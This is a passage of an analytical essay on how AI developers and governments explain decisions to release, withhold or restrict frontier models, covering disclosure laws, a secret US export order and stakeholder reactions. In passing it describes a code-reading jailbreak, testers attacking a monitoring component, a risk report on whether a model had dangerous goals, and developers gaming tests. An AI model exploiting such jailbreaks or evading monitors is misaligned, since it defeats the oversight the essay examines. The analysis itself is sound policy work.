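Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared how two developers had tried to show that they cared about safety. OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. Researchers found it useful, but Imbrie and colleagues judged it less successful as a signal of concern for safety, because OpenAI had launched ChatGPT four months earlier and set off a rush among its competitors. Google, for example, created a "green lane" to speed products through its safety and ethics reviews.

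Anthropic held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released something similar. The report counted this as an instalment cost because Anthropic was accepting a loss of future revenue. It said the delay showed Anthropic's willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have caused.

The comparison is a little generous to Anthropic. A delay is a signal only if people know about it, and outsiders depended largely on Anthropic to learn that it had a product ready and why it was waiting. Anyone could at least read and criticize OpenAI's system card. The comparison is more convincing about OpenAI, because a company's most visible action will affect its reputation more than a document that few people open.

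Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out in October 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive, told colleagues in an email that he had reprimanded her. He said the report was dangerous to the company while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. Toner defended the report as an academic paper. Mowshowitz (2023), in *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, quotes the *New York Times* on Altman's reasoning: "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight."

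Altman then tried to have Toner replaced. According to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*, he spoke to directors one by one, and when they compared notes they concluded that he had falsely claimed that some of them supported her removal. Toner later accused him of lying to directors to push her out (*OpenAI Helen Toner speaks*). Another director, Tasha McCauley, gave a similar account in court (*Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, 2026). Both women had voted to fire Altman, so they had a reason to remember his conduct unfavourably. Altman called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied that it was manipulative.

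The board fired Altman in November 2023 and gave little reason beyond saying he had not been "consistently candid". Even Emmett Shear, whom it appointed to replace him, could not get a full explanation. Most of the staff threatened to leave, Altman was back within five days, and Toner lost her board seat. The quarrel over the report probably contributed to the firing, but the directors had other complaints, and outsiders did not know how much each one mattered.

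Altman was right that a director's criticism carries weight. Toner had something to lose by publishing hers, so readers had more reason to believe her than to believe a competitor who said the same thing. But a company that punishes such criticism makes its own reassurances less believable, because outsiders can no longer assume that insiders who stay silent agree.

### Does lost revenue prove anything?

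A developer that withholds a model gives up sales that it can't easily make up later, because leading models earn back much of their training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. This makes withholding look like an expensive and therefore believable signal.

But lost revenue is poor evidence that a model is dangerous. A signal separates honest companies from bluffers when it costs bluffers more, and withholding a model costs them less. Suppose Heron would earn Larkfield $500 million a year if it were as good as Larkfield says, and $20 million if it were mediocre. Withholding it would cost Larkfield $500 million a year if the company were honest, but only $20 million if it were bluffing.

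Withholding a model is better evidence of how much a company cares about safety when others have confirmed the model's value. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox suggested that many people would have paid for Mythos Preview, so Anthropic probably gave up substantial revenue by withholding it.

It is harder to say how much the developer gave up, because withholding a model can also bring in business. *Release tension* points out that software companies such as Cursor had let customers switch freely between different developers' models. These companies could not build on a model they had no access to, so some of their customers might move to the developer's own tools, such as Anthropic's Claude Code. A sceptic should subtract such gains when estimating what the developer gave up.

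### Promises and deposits

A company can limit its later choices by promising in advance what it will do. A sceptic has some reason to believe the promise if outsiders can tell when the company has broken it and if breaking it would harm the company.

Many promises fail because people can't agree on what the company said. ControlAI's *Artificial Guarantees*, a campaign group's list of developers' statements and later actions, says Anthropic promised not to advance the state of the art, then released Claude 3.5 Sonnet and boasted that it "raises the industry bar for intelligence". In an earlier argument about Claude 3, a defender of Anthropic said the company's statements had been closer to staying level with the leaders than to staying behind them. ControlAI wants stricter regulation and chose its examples accordingly, but a promise that reasonable people can read either way did not constrain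 Anthropic much.

A developer may face few consequences for breaking even a clear promise. It might lose few customers, since people often keep using AI from companies they distrust, and it can announce a new policy and say that circumstances have changed.

Larkfield could back its warning with a reducible cost. Before announcing that Heron is dangerous, it could deposit $50 million with a third party and get the money back only if the outside test from the worked example confirmed the claim. If Heron were harmless, the test would contradict the claim nine times out of ten, so Larkfield would lose $45 million on average. If Heron were dangerous, the test would miss the danger one time in ten, and the average loss would be $5 million. A false alarm that brought in publicity worth $30 million would therefore lose money on average, but Larkfield could still afford an honest warning.

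Unlike lost revenue, the deposit costs bluffers more than honest companies. It works only if Larkfield cannot influence the test.

### Who checks the developer?

Developers already publish a lot about their own tests, but Samadi (2026) observed that the evidence that matters most to a decision can remain inside the company. Samadi's paper, *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, compared eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with the companies' safety frameworks.

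Outsiders can still learn something by reading such documents closely. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, describes several ways Mythos 5 had become less safe. For example, it was worse at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material it read and at handling conversations about self-harm. Anthropic had reported these problems, but under a reassuring headline. The researchers found similar setbacks in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5. A careful reader can correct a developer's emphasis this way but cannot discover results the developer left out.

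Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept (*AI giants work hand in hand with the Pentagon contracts reveal*) that companies have a conflict of interest when they report the risks of their own products, and that the public would do better to rely on independent assessment. Most people would probably believe such an assessment more readily, since Americans trust independent experts far more than AI companies to make decisions about AI.

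A sceptic should trust an outside tester only if it is free to publish results the developer dislikes. If the developer pays the tester, picks the tasks and can stop publication, the public will mainly see favourable results. The UK's AI Security Institute looks fairly independent by this standard, because it confirmed much of what Anthropic had said about Mythos Preview and later published damaging findings about GPT-6 Astra. But it relied on the developers for early access, and a tester that expects to need access again may hesitate to offend them.

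### A warning without details

An outside test is hardest to arrange when the evidence itself is dangerous. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic asked the public to take a discovery seriously but would say almost nothing about it.

The discovery concerned cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. Much of it relies on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can easily multiply two large prime numbers, but finding the primes from the answer can take impractically long. A powerful enough quantum computer could find them fast enough, so governments had for years been urging organisations to move to "post-quantum" methods, which use different mathematics.

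On 2 December, three US agencies said that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". However, the National Security Agency (NSA) separately told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to post-quantum methods (Matishak and Martin, *Feds*, 2026).

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) backed up the Americans the next day. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", according to Martin's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (2026), a report for the cybersecurity news site The Record. Whitehouse said the discovery was unrelated to a theoretical attack on newer methods that Anthropic had published that Monday, but he would not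 name the algorithms or say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer.

OpenAI and Anthropic published their joint statement on 5 December. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and did not affect the US post-quantum standards. The companies said that the public faced no immediate threat, and that they had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

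The statement is a weak public justification. It gives a reason for secrecy (other people could use the findings) and describes what the companies are doing in the meantime. But it contains no evidence that a reader could examine, and it gives no date or conditions for publishing the rest.

### What the British confirmation adds

Whitehouse's remarks make it very unlikely that the companies invented or misunderstood the discovery, because the NCSC employs people who can judge such work, does not sell AI models, and would look foolish if the discovery turned out to be worthless. Britain's confirmation also shows that the weakness is in algorithms people use now.

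The NCSC's statement adds less to the American one than a second, independent test would. The NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and Whitehouse did not say how it had confirmed that the discovery was valid. In the worked example, one confirmation raised the reader's belief from 43 to 87 per cent. A second test whose errors were unrelated to those of the first would raise it to 98 per cent. If the second body had only repeated the first one's conclusion, it would stay at 87 per cent.

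Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet security company Cloudflare, is a weaker witness. He wrote that his company had been "briefed on something" and that it was "a big deal", according to LBC's *Government not underestimating threat to online security, minister insists*. Asked what was affected, he said people should assume anything using RSA or elliptic curve cryptography, two very common methods, as Gongora recounts in *Digital security*. But Prince may have heard the briefing without checking the mathematics, and Cloudflare sells security services.

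Outsiders still have to take the severity of the weakness on trust. A cryptographer might call an attack new and valid whether it could break a code in an afternoon or made the code a thousand times easier to break but still needed longer than the age of the universe. Whitehouse also did not vouch for the AI companies' part in the discovery. He said that questions about who had made it, and why the details were secret, were "for NSA". The US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed the discoveries, but they did not confirm how much of the work the models had done, which is the part that reflects best on OpenAI and Anthropic.

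The agencies have interests of their own. The NSA protects American secrets and also tries to read those of other countries, so it may have reasons for secrecy that have little to do with protecting the public. Both governments had wanted organisations to adopt post-quantum methods long before the discovery, and an alarming but unspecified threat helped them argue for this.

### Judging by what people do

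When people can't show their evidence, their actions may reveal what they believe. OpenAI and Anthropic said they would finish moving their own systems to post-quantum methods in the first half of 2027, though they had previously expected the move to take several years. This works like a reducible cost, because the companies pay for the hurried work now and the money will have been well spent if the weaknesses are as serious as they suggest. Outsiders will be able to check part of this promise, since anyone who connects to a public website can see which encryption it offers.

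The British government acted less dramatically, with the NCSC keeping its target dates of 2031 for the most important services and 2035 for everything else, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*. Whitehouse called this timetable "sufficient", though he wanted organisations to move faster if they could. He may have thought the weakness was modest, or he may have known that hospitals and banks can't replace their systems in six months, whatever the danger. Outsiders don't know which, so they can't infer much about the weakness from the British dates.

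Two competitors speaking together is also some evidence. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) noted that the companies rarely do this because their chief executives are rivals. OpenAI would not normally help Anthropic exaggerate its achievements, but here both companies benefit if people believe that AI can now find flaws in the internet's foundations. Their rivalry is therefore a weaker safeguard against exaggeration than usual.

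The companies could have offered more without helping an attacker much. They could have published a cryptographic hash of their findings, as Anthropic did for the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so that people could later confirm what the companies had known in December. They could also have shown the work to a few named cryptographers from outside the companies and the government, who would publish only their opinion of its severity. A public demonstration, such as breaking a coded message supplied by a sceptic, would be more convincing, but it would reveal which algorithm was weak and would be impossible if the weakness was still theoretical.

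How much evidence a sceptic needs depends on what the companies are asking for. A bank deciding whether to update its encryption needs very little. If updating early costs $1 million and a break-in would cost $50 million, the bank should update early if doing so reduces the chance of a break-in by more than 2 percentage points. The British confirmation is probably enough to persuade the bank that it would.

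OpenAI and Anthropic also wanted people to accept that they should continue the research. The *New York Times* had reported that the NSA asked them to suspend it, and the companies argued in their statement that slowing down legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Whitehouse's confirmation doesn't support that argument, because he vouched only for a piece of mathematics. Someone who fully believes him can still doubt that two private companies should be looking for more of it.

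## What must developers explain to governments, and what do governments explain in turn?

OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government far more about their cryptographic discoveries than they told the public. Ordinary releases are now split in a similar way under rules in California, New York and the European Union (EU), with developers publishing one account of a powerful model and filing another with officials. The rules mostly require test results, and only the EU's require reasons for the decision. Governments themselves have also begun to restrict models. In June 2026 the US government took two of Anthropic's models out of use and gave the public almost no explanation.

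### Three sets of rules

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, was the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from developers of the most advanced models, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect a year later. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed amendments that copy most of California's law. Both laws face some political risk because the Trump administration wants a single federal law instead of separate state laws, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

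The EU's Code of Practice is voluntary, but it describes one way to meet binding obligations under the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The European Commission received information from developers and discussed compliance with them for a year before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. Its AI Office can now demand documents, get access to models for testing, order developers to reduce risks, and impose fines, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

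The table compares what each set of rules requires of a large developer. In the two states, a large developer is a company with annual revenue above $500 million and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Voluntary, but the AI Act behind it is enforceable |
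| What the public gets | Intended uses, restrictions, and summaries of risk assessments and their results | Same as California | A summary of risks and safeguards, if necessary to assess or reduce the risks |
| When | Before or at release | Before or at release | No fixed date |
| What officials get | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | Same as California | A full report on the model by the day it goes on the market, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
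| What the developer may remove | Trade secrets and material that affects cybersecurity, public safety, national security or legal compliance | Same as California | From the public summary, commercial secrets and anything that would weaken safeguards. From the officials' copy, only what national security law requires |
| Reasons for releasing the model | Not required | Not required | Required, but only in the officials' copy |
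| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

New York also requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them, and to renew it every two years.

### Results or reasons?

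The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a developer to publish a "justification" only when it makes a material change to its safety framework or redacts a document. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act, has the same two requirements. Neither state requires a justification for releasing a model. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model, so readers can learn the general procedure but not how the developer applied it to a particular model.

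If Larkfield released Heron in California, it could comply by summarising its tests, reporting that Heron broke into 31 of 50 systems, and saying how far outside testers were involved. It would not have to reveal that its committee was split, that it had considered a version with a filter, or what would make it withdraw the model.

Larkfield might not have to report the break-ins. Both states define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that escapes control, or a model that commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision. A criminal who used Heron to break into a hospital would presumably be supervising it. The developers withheld Heron and Claude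 Mythos Preview mainly because of the danger from such criminals, and much of that danger appears to fall outside the definition.

The European rules require developers to explain more. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) includes a measure called "Reasons for proceeding". Under this measure, a developer must explain to the AI Office in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail, and describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it. This covers four of the five parts of a justification, but the developer does not have to say which alternatives it considered.

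The AI Office also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder for developers to rely on hand-picked examples, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A developer that uses the 15-day extension must still send its reasons for the release without delay, so officials can see the argument before they see all the evidence. If something later undermines the argument, the developer must update the report.

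European citizens may see none of this reasoning. The public summary need only include high-level descriptions of the risk assessment and the safeguards, so a developer could comply with the Code while telling the public no more about its reasons than California requires.

In 2025, developers put off publishing documents by saying that a model was experimental. The California and New York laws settle this recurring argument. Under both, a developer "deploys" a model by making it available for a third party to use, whatever the developer calls it, unless the third party's main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Developers could still argue over early partners, since a company that tries a model on its own software is both using and evaluating it.

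### What if the developer withholds the model?

All three sets of rules require their main report only when a developer releases a model, so a developer that withholds one does not have to tell the public why. When OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, SB 53 did not require it to publish a transparency report because it had not deployed the model, and the little it told the public was voluntary. If staff had used the model internally, California's Office of Emergency Services might have received a confidential summary of the risks.

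The state laws prohibit a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and in good faith. In principle, this makes exaggerating danger more expensive. But the largest penalty for a first violation in either state is $1 million. A false alarm about Heron could bring Larkfield publicity worth $30 million, so Larkfield would come out ahead even if the state caught it every time.

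### One decision, several versions

Most people learned about Mythos Preview only from Anthropic's announcement or news reports about it. Readers who looked further could find a short account of the decision to withhold the model from the public in the system card. They could also find a separate risk report, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which examined whether the model might cause harm on its own. This question mattered even without a public release because Anthropic's staff were already using the model heavily.

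In the public version of the risk report, Anthropic cut passages that would have made misuse easier and passages that would have revealed commercial information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". It gave the full text to an internal Stress-Testing Team and to technical employees more broadly, and promised to show it to some external reviewers. It said it would ask all of them whether the redactions were appropriate.

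This is better than letting a report's author decide alone what to remove. But Anthropic employs some of these reviewers and chooses the others, and the rule does not require it to publish their comments.

One of the cuts is in Anthropic's argument that Mythos Preview was unlikely to have dangerous goals of its own. Anthropic reasoned partly that it had developed earlier models in similar ways and they had shown no sign of such goals. It admitted that this reasoning was weaker than before, because Mythos Preview was unusually far ahead of its predecessor in ability. Anthropic disclosed in a footnote to the argument that it had removed some content there to protect its intellectual property. The public can't tell whether the missing material is a minor technical detail or the best evidence for the claim.

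Anthropic revised the public version three days after publishing it to clarify that its testers had attacked one key component of its monitoring system, not the whole system. Anyone who read only the first version could have been too confident in the monitoring.

Regulators get a different version from the public. Once a developer that has signed the Code puts a model on the EU market, the AI Office is entitled to a report that includes the commercial secrets. California's public records law exempts the confidential summaries of risks from internal use, so citizens can't request them. From 2027, the state's Office of Emergency Services must report annually on serious incidents, but only with anonymised and combined figures. New York's first such report is due in 2028.

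Lazar argues for explaining dangerous matters to the public's representatives in private, which supports withholding dangerous details from the public better than it supports withholding trade secrets. The public also needs some assurance that the published version is faithful to the full one. An official who has read both could confirm this in a sentence without revealing anything withheld, but none of the three sets of rules requires it. California does require developers to keep the unredacted text for five years, so someone could check the redacted version against it later.

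### Eighteen days without Fable

On Friday 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government ordered it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m., and the company had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

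The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak that involved asking Fable 5 to read particular code and fix its flaws. Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, had found the jailbreak, as Gold reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had seen a demonstration that uncovered a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find.

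On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to a limited group of "trusted" US organisations. On 30 June it lifted the remaining controls on both models, and Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in a letter seen by Reuters that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards and future releases, and report malicious activity (Hindustan Times, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models, restoration begins tomorrow*).

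Outsiders can't tell from these commitments why a model that was too dangerous on 12 June was safe enough on 30 June. Anthropic had already been monitoring Fable 5 for attacks, and it said the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. Anthropic may have fixed something important during those 18 days, or officials may have decided they had overreacted. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 and "ensure alignment across the US Government", which may mean that some agencies had disagreed with others. Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*, pointed out that the department had never explained the controls it was lifting.

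Most of what the public knows about the evidence comes from Anthropic, which wanted its products back on sale. The government may have had better grounds than Anthropic described. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards a more general jailbreak before the launch, and officials may have had classified information. But if officials had a good case, they left it to the company they were restricting to explain it to the public.

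### On what legal authority?

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) concludes that the order most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an activity that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters to companies that sell semiconductors to China, usually about particular customers. An order covering every foreigner worldwide was unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

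A private letter makes some sense when it concerns one suspicious buyer, because publicity would warn the buyer. This reason doesn't apply to an order that shuts down a product, because all its users will notice.

The government's silence also encouraged people to look for other motives. In February the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Just Security reported speculation that the government was targeting the company. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases by the leading developers. The Commerce Department could have answered both points by explaining what the threat was, what would remove it, and whether other companies' models had the same weakness.

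### The request to OpenAI

In the same month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its forthcoming GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. Sam Altman told his staff that OpenAI would comply by offering a preview to a few business customers, with the administration approving each one, according to press reports quoted in *Are frontier models really too dangerous?*. Altman did not object to extensive safety testing but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." OpenAI said such a process should not become the long-term default.

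The request to OpenAI is some evidence that officials were worried about advanced models in general and were not just punishing Anthropic. But OpenAI got its request before its launch and could prepare its customers, while Anthropic got an order after its launch and had to cut its customers off that evening.

A request gives outsiders even less to examine than a secret order does. The government doesn't need to name a legal power to make a request, and there is no licence requirement to lift when the request ends. OpenAI could in theory have refused, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. In that position a company may treat a request much like an order, without having anything in writing to challenge.

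*Are frontier models really too dangerous?* shows how readily people supply their own explanations. It suggests that the restrictions were great marketing for the developers and that an authoritarian government might use the delay to shape what the models tell people. It offers no evidence that either company's model was changed this way. Officials could have made that suspicion less plausible by publishing what they were testing for.

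### A review with secret criteria

The White House also runs a voluntary programme in which developers let the government test their most advanced models before release. On 4 August, Axios reported that the White House would not publish its updated framework for these tests. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the public would not learn which companies the framework covers, what criteria the testers use, which "trusted partners" can get early access, or why a model passes or fails.

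Cato argued that this secrecy invites suspicion of favouritism. People may think that a model passed or failed because its developer has friends or enemies in the White House. Outsiders cannot check this, because they cannot compare how the testers treated similar models. Cato also asked whether a developer that made a false safety claim would still be liable for harm if the government had approved the model.

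Cato concluded that a framework that raises more questions than it answers is worse than none. This goes too far because it assumes that the purpose of testing is to reassure people, when testing can also find faults. If government testers discover a dangerous jailbreak and the developer fixes it, users are safer even if they never hear about it. The secret review may well lead to better decisions without justifying them to the public.

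The case for secrecy is strongest for the details of attacks. People can copy a published jailbreak until someone fixes it, and a similar trick may work on other companies' models. Officials might also want to hide the names of organisations with early access, since thieves could try to steal a model through them. But Anthropic published the names of its main partners in April, so it evidently thought this risk was acceptable.

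Secrecy about the criteria is harder to defend, even if the aim is to keep developers from training their models to pass the test. According to Cato, the companies under review may be the only outsiders who know what the test covers. Hiding the criteria from everyone else wouldn't stop those companies from gaming the test and would put uninvited developers at a disadvantage.

The White House could publish which models it reviews, which dangers it tests for, what counts as passing and who does the testing, while keeping the test questions, the jailbreaks and any unrepaired flaws secret. Cato accepts targeted restrictions on disclosure like these.

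### Publicity and appeal

Daniels and Sabin's conditions of publicity and appeal apply to a government at least as well as to a health insurer. The June order failed the publicity condition almost completely, because the US government published neither the order nor its reasons for removing a model that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use. California, by contrast, requires a developer that removes a paragraph from a safety report to say what kind of material it removed and why.

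Some of this silence may have been justified at first, because officials who were still investigating might not have known whether the jailbreak worked on other models. But they could have published the legal basis, the type of danger and a date for reviewing the order, since none of these would have helped an attacker. When Lutnick announced that the controls were ending, he could also have said what had changed.

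The government did somewhat better on appeal, since Anthropic objected and got the order reversed in less than three weeks. But Anthropic did this through private talks with the government that had imposed the order, whereas a proper appeal would go to someone else. A smaller company might not have got the same attention. Customers and foreign researchers had no part in the talks, and the UK's AI Security Institute lost access too. The talks also produced no public ruling that the next developer could cite.

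An elected government has a better claim than Anthropic or OpenAI to decide who may use a dangerous model. This answers part of Lazar's question about authority, but the government must still follow known rules when it decides. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Cato, which is usually wary of regulation, also wanted Congress to take over the framework for testing. In Europe, the files that developers send to the AI Office are confidential, but anyone can read the rules on what those files must contain.

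## Which reasons do different groups ask for and accept?

Under the European rules, officials can read a developer's reasons for releasing a model, while the public may get only a summary of the risks. Customers, staff and investors also hear different reasons for the same decision, because they stand to gain or lose different things. A bank without access to a powerful model may worry mainly that its competitors have it, while an engineer who helped build it may worry that nobody can control it.

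### The public

The public is affected by a model's benefits and harms but has little influence over its release. Developers mostly tell people either that a model is safe enough to use or that it is too dangerous to release.

On 18 August 2026 Just Capital, a US non-profit that studies what Americans want from companies, asked 1,000 adults online about another option, pausing or slowing AI development so that each release could be evaluated more carefully. According to Just Capital's *Americans Are Worried About AI Safety*, 72 per cent of all adults and 78 per cent of daily AI users supported this. Fifty-five per cent of all adults and 72 per cent of daily users said a slowdown would increase their trust in AI models.

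Daily AI users would lose the most from a delay, and they worried more about its downsides than adults overall. For example, 46 per cent of them thought more competition from Chinese models would be a major problem, compared with 33 per cent of all adults. But the figures for daily users were higher on all these questions, so they may just have firmer opinions about AI than people who seldom use it.

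At least 17 per cent of adults (72 minus 55) supported a slowdown without saying it would make them trust the models more. They might want the checks for safety and still distrust whoever runs them.

The poll probably overstates how patiently people would wait, because the proposal came with a benefit and nobody had to give up a particular model they wanted. The participants were also not a random sample, so Just Capital could not calculate a margin of error.

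Supporters of a slowdown disagreed about what needed fixing. Their top concerns were data privacy and security (21 per cent), harm or loss of control (20 per cent) and accuracy (16 per cent), while 23 per cent named no specific concern. Any single reason for delaying a model would therefore address the main worry of at most about a fifth of them.

It is less clear who they want to do the checking, because the published figures conflict. Just Capital says that daily users most often chose a federal agency like the Food and Drug Administration, at 23 per cent, but also that 29 per cent of them chose a coalition of AI industry leaders. The 23 per cent probably refers to all adults.

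Companies that consult outsiders about AI mostly do so to make products more valuable to customers or to comply with rules, according to *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025). The paper draws on a survey of 130 people who work on AI systems and interviews with ten of them. About three-quarters of the participants came from a research recruitment platform, so they may not be typical of staff at OpenAI or Anthropic. If the leading developers behave the same way, they probably won't ask people who will never buy a model what they think of its release.

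### Users

Users hope a release will bring a better tool, but it can also take away one they rely on. In *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026) collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit forums between October 2022 and December 2025. They used language models to sort the posts by mood and topic, then compared posts from before and after each release. The table shows four of the largest shifts.

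| Release | Change in share of positive posts (points) | Change in share of negative posts (points) | What people discussed more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | −10.5 | Programming, with a coding tool that had just become widely available |
| Grok 3 | +4.2 | +8.0 | Unmet expectations, unreliable service and Elon Musk's politics |
| GPT-5 | −3.5 | +10.3 | The loss of the previous model, GPT-4o |
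| DeepSeek R1 | −8.1 | +16.0 | Errors, downtime and failed attempts to use it |

Many of the complaints were about access. DeepSeek R1 impressed people technically, but so many tried to use it at once that the service kept failing. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, it demonstrated real-time voice conversation and other features that most users could not yet try. The share of posts about a gap between expectations and reality rose by 19.4 points, the largest increase for any topic in the study. People wanted to know who would get the features, when, and on which subscription.

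The release of GPT-5 caused a different problem because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o and replaced it with the new model. Some users had grown attached to GPT-4o, and others had built their writing or coding routines around it. Telling them that GPT-5 was more capable did not answer their complaint that they had lost something that worked.

The release of Claude 4 was popular, but complaints about prices and usage limits still increased afterward. Rahimzadeh and colleagues advise developers to announce only what people can use at launch and to keep established models available during a transition.

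Reddit users tend to be more technical and quicker to try new products than most people. The study also can't separate the effect of a developer's explanation from that of the release itself. It ends before the withholding decisions of 2026, which may have frustrated users less than the GPT-4o launch did, since Anthropic said from the start that the public would not get Mythos Preview.

Users' complaints can be consistent with the poll, in which daily users wanted slower releases. A person can want developers to take more time before a launch and still be annoyed when the launched product doesn't work. A developer that delays a model for safety could satisfy both wishes by giving a date, or at least a condition, for its release.

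### Researchers

Researchers want to study a model, build on it and check its developer's claims. In interviews about GPT-2, many said that labs should not decide what to publish by predicting misuse. Those interviews are dated, because leading models have since become commercial products that outsiders seldom expect to download.

Some researchers who objected to release decisions in 2025 and 2026 asked for specific information rather than the full model. xAI's critics wanted the missing safety report on Grok 4, and Heidy Khlaaf wanted a false-positive rate for Mythos Preview. These are the views of a few outspoken people, some of them at competing companies, so they don't show what most researchers think.

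How much a researcher loses when a developer withholds a model depends on the claim they want to check. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old. Other mathematicians can check the proof without the model, though they can't use it on their own problems. A safety researcher who wants to know whether the same model deceives its users has to test it. Publishing impressive results from a withheld model may therefore satisfy mathematicians while making safety researchers more impatient.

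### Banks outside Project Glasswing

Banks had a lot to lose from Mythos Preview, because many run old software full of undiscovered flaws. Anthropic's argument for giving defenders a head start made banks outside the programme want access more, since they also had systems to defend.

On 16 April 2026, nine days after the announcement, Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British chief executives had shown "significant" interest and that British banks would get access "in the next week". White also said Anthropic was putting its own safeguards and limits on the product because it knew how powerful the model could be, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ready to Offer Mythos to British Banks* (2026).

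Five days later Germany's central bank president, Joachim Nagel, called for all relevant institutions to have access "to avoid competitive distortions". The Indian Express' *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that he also called the model a double-edged sword and wanted authorities to prevent its misuse. Nagel thus accepted that the model was dangerous but argued that this was no reason to exclude banks. Because he wasn't asking for general release, Anthropic's argument against it doesn't apply to his request.

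Anthropic was by then preparing to give other European banks access. According to Antena 3's Romanian report *Băncile europene ar putea primi acces la Mythos*, anonymous sources said this would take days or weeks and would involve checks that banks used the model safely. JPMorganChase was the only bank Anthropic had publicly named as having access, but one source said Bank of America had also belonged to Project Glasswing from the start. An excluded bank therefore couldn't be sure which competitors already had the model or why Anthropic had chosen them.

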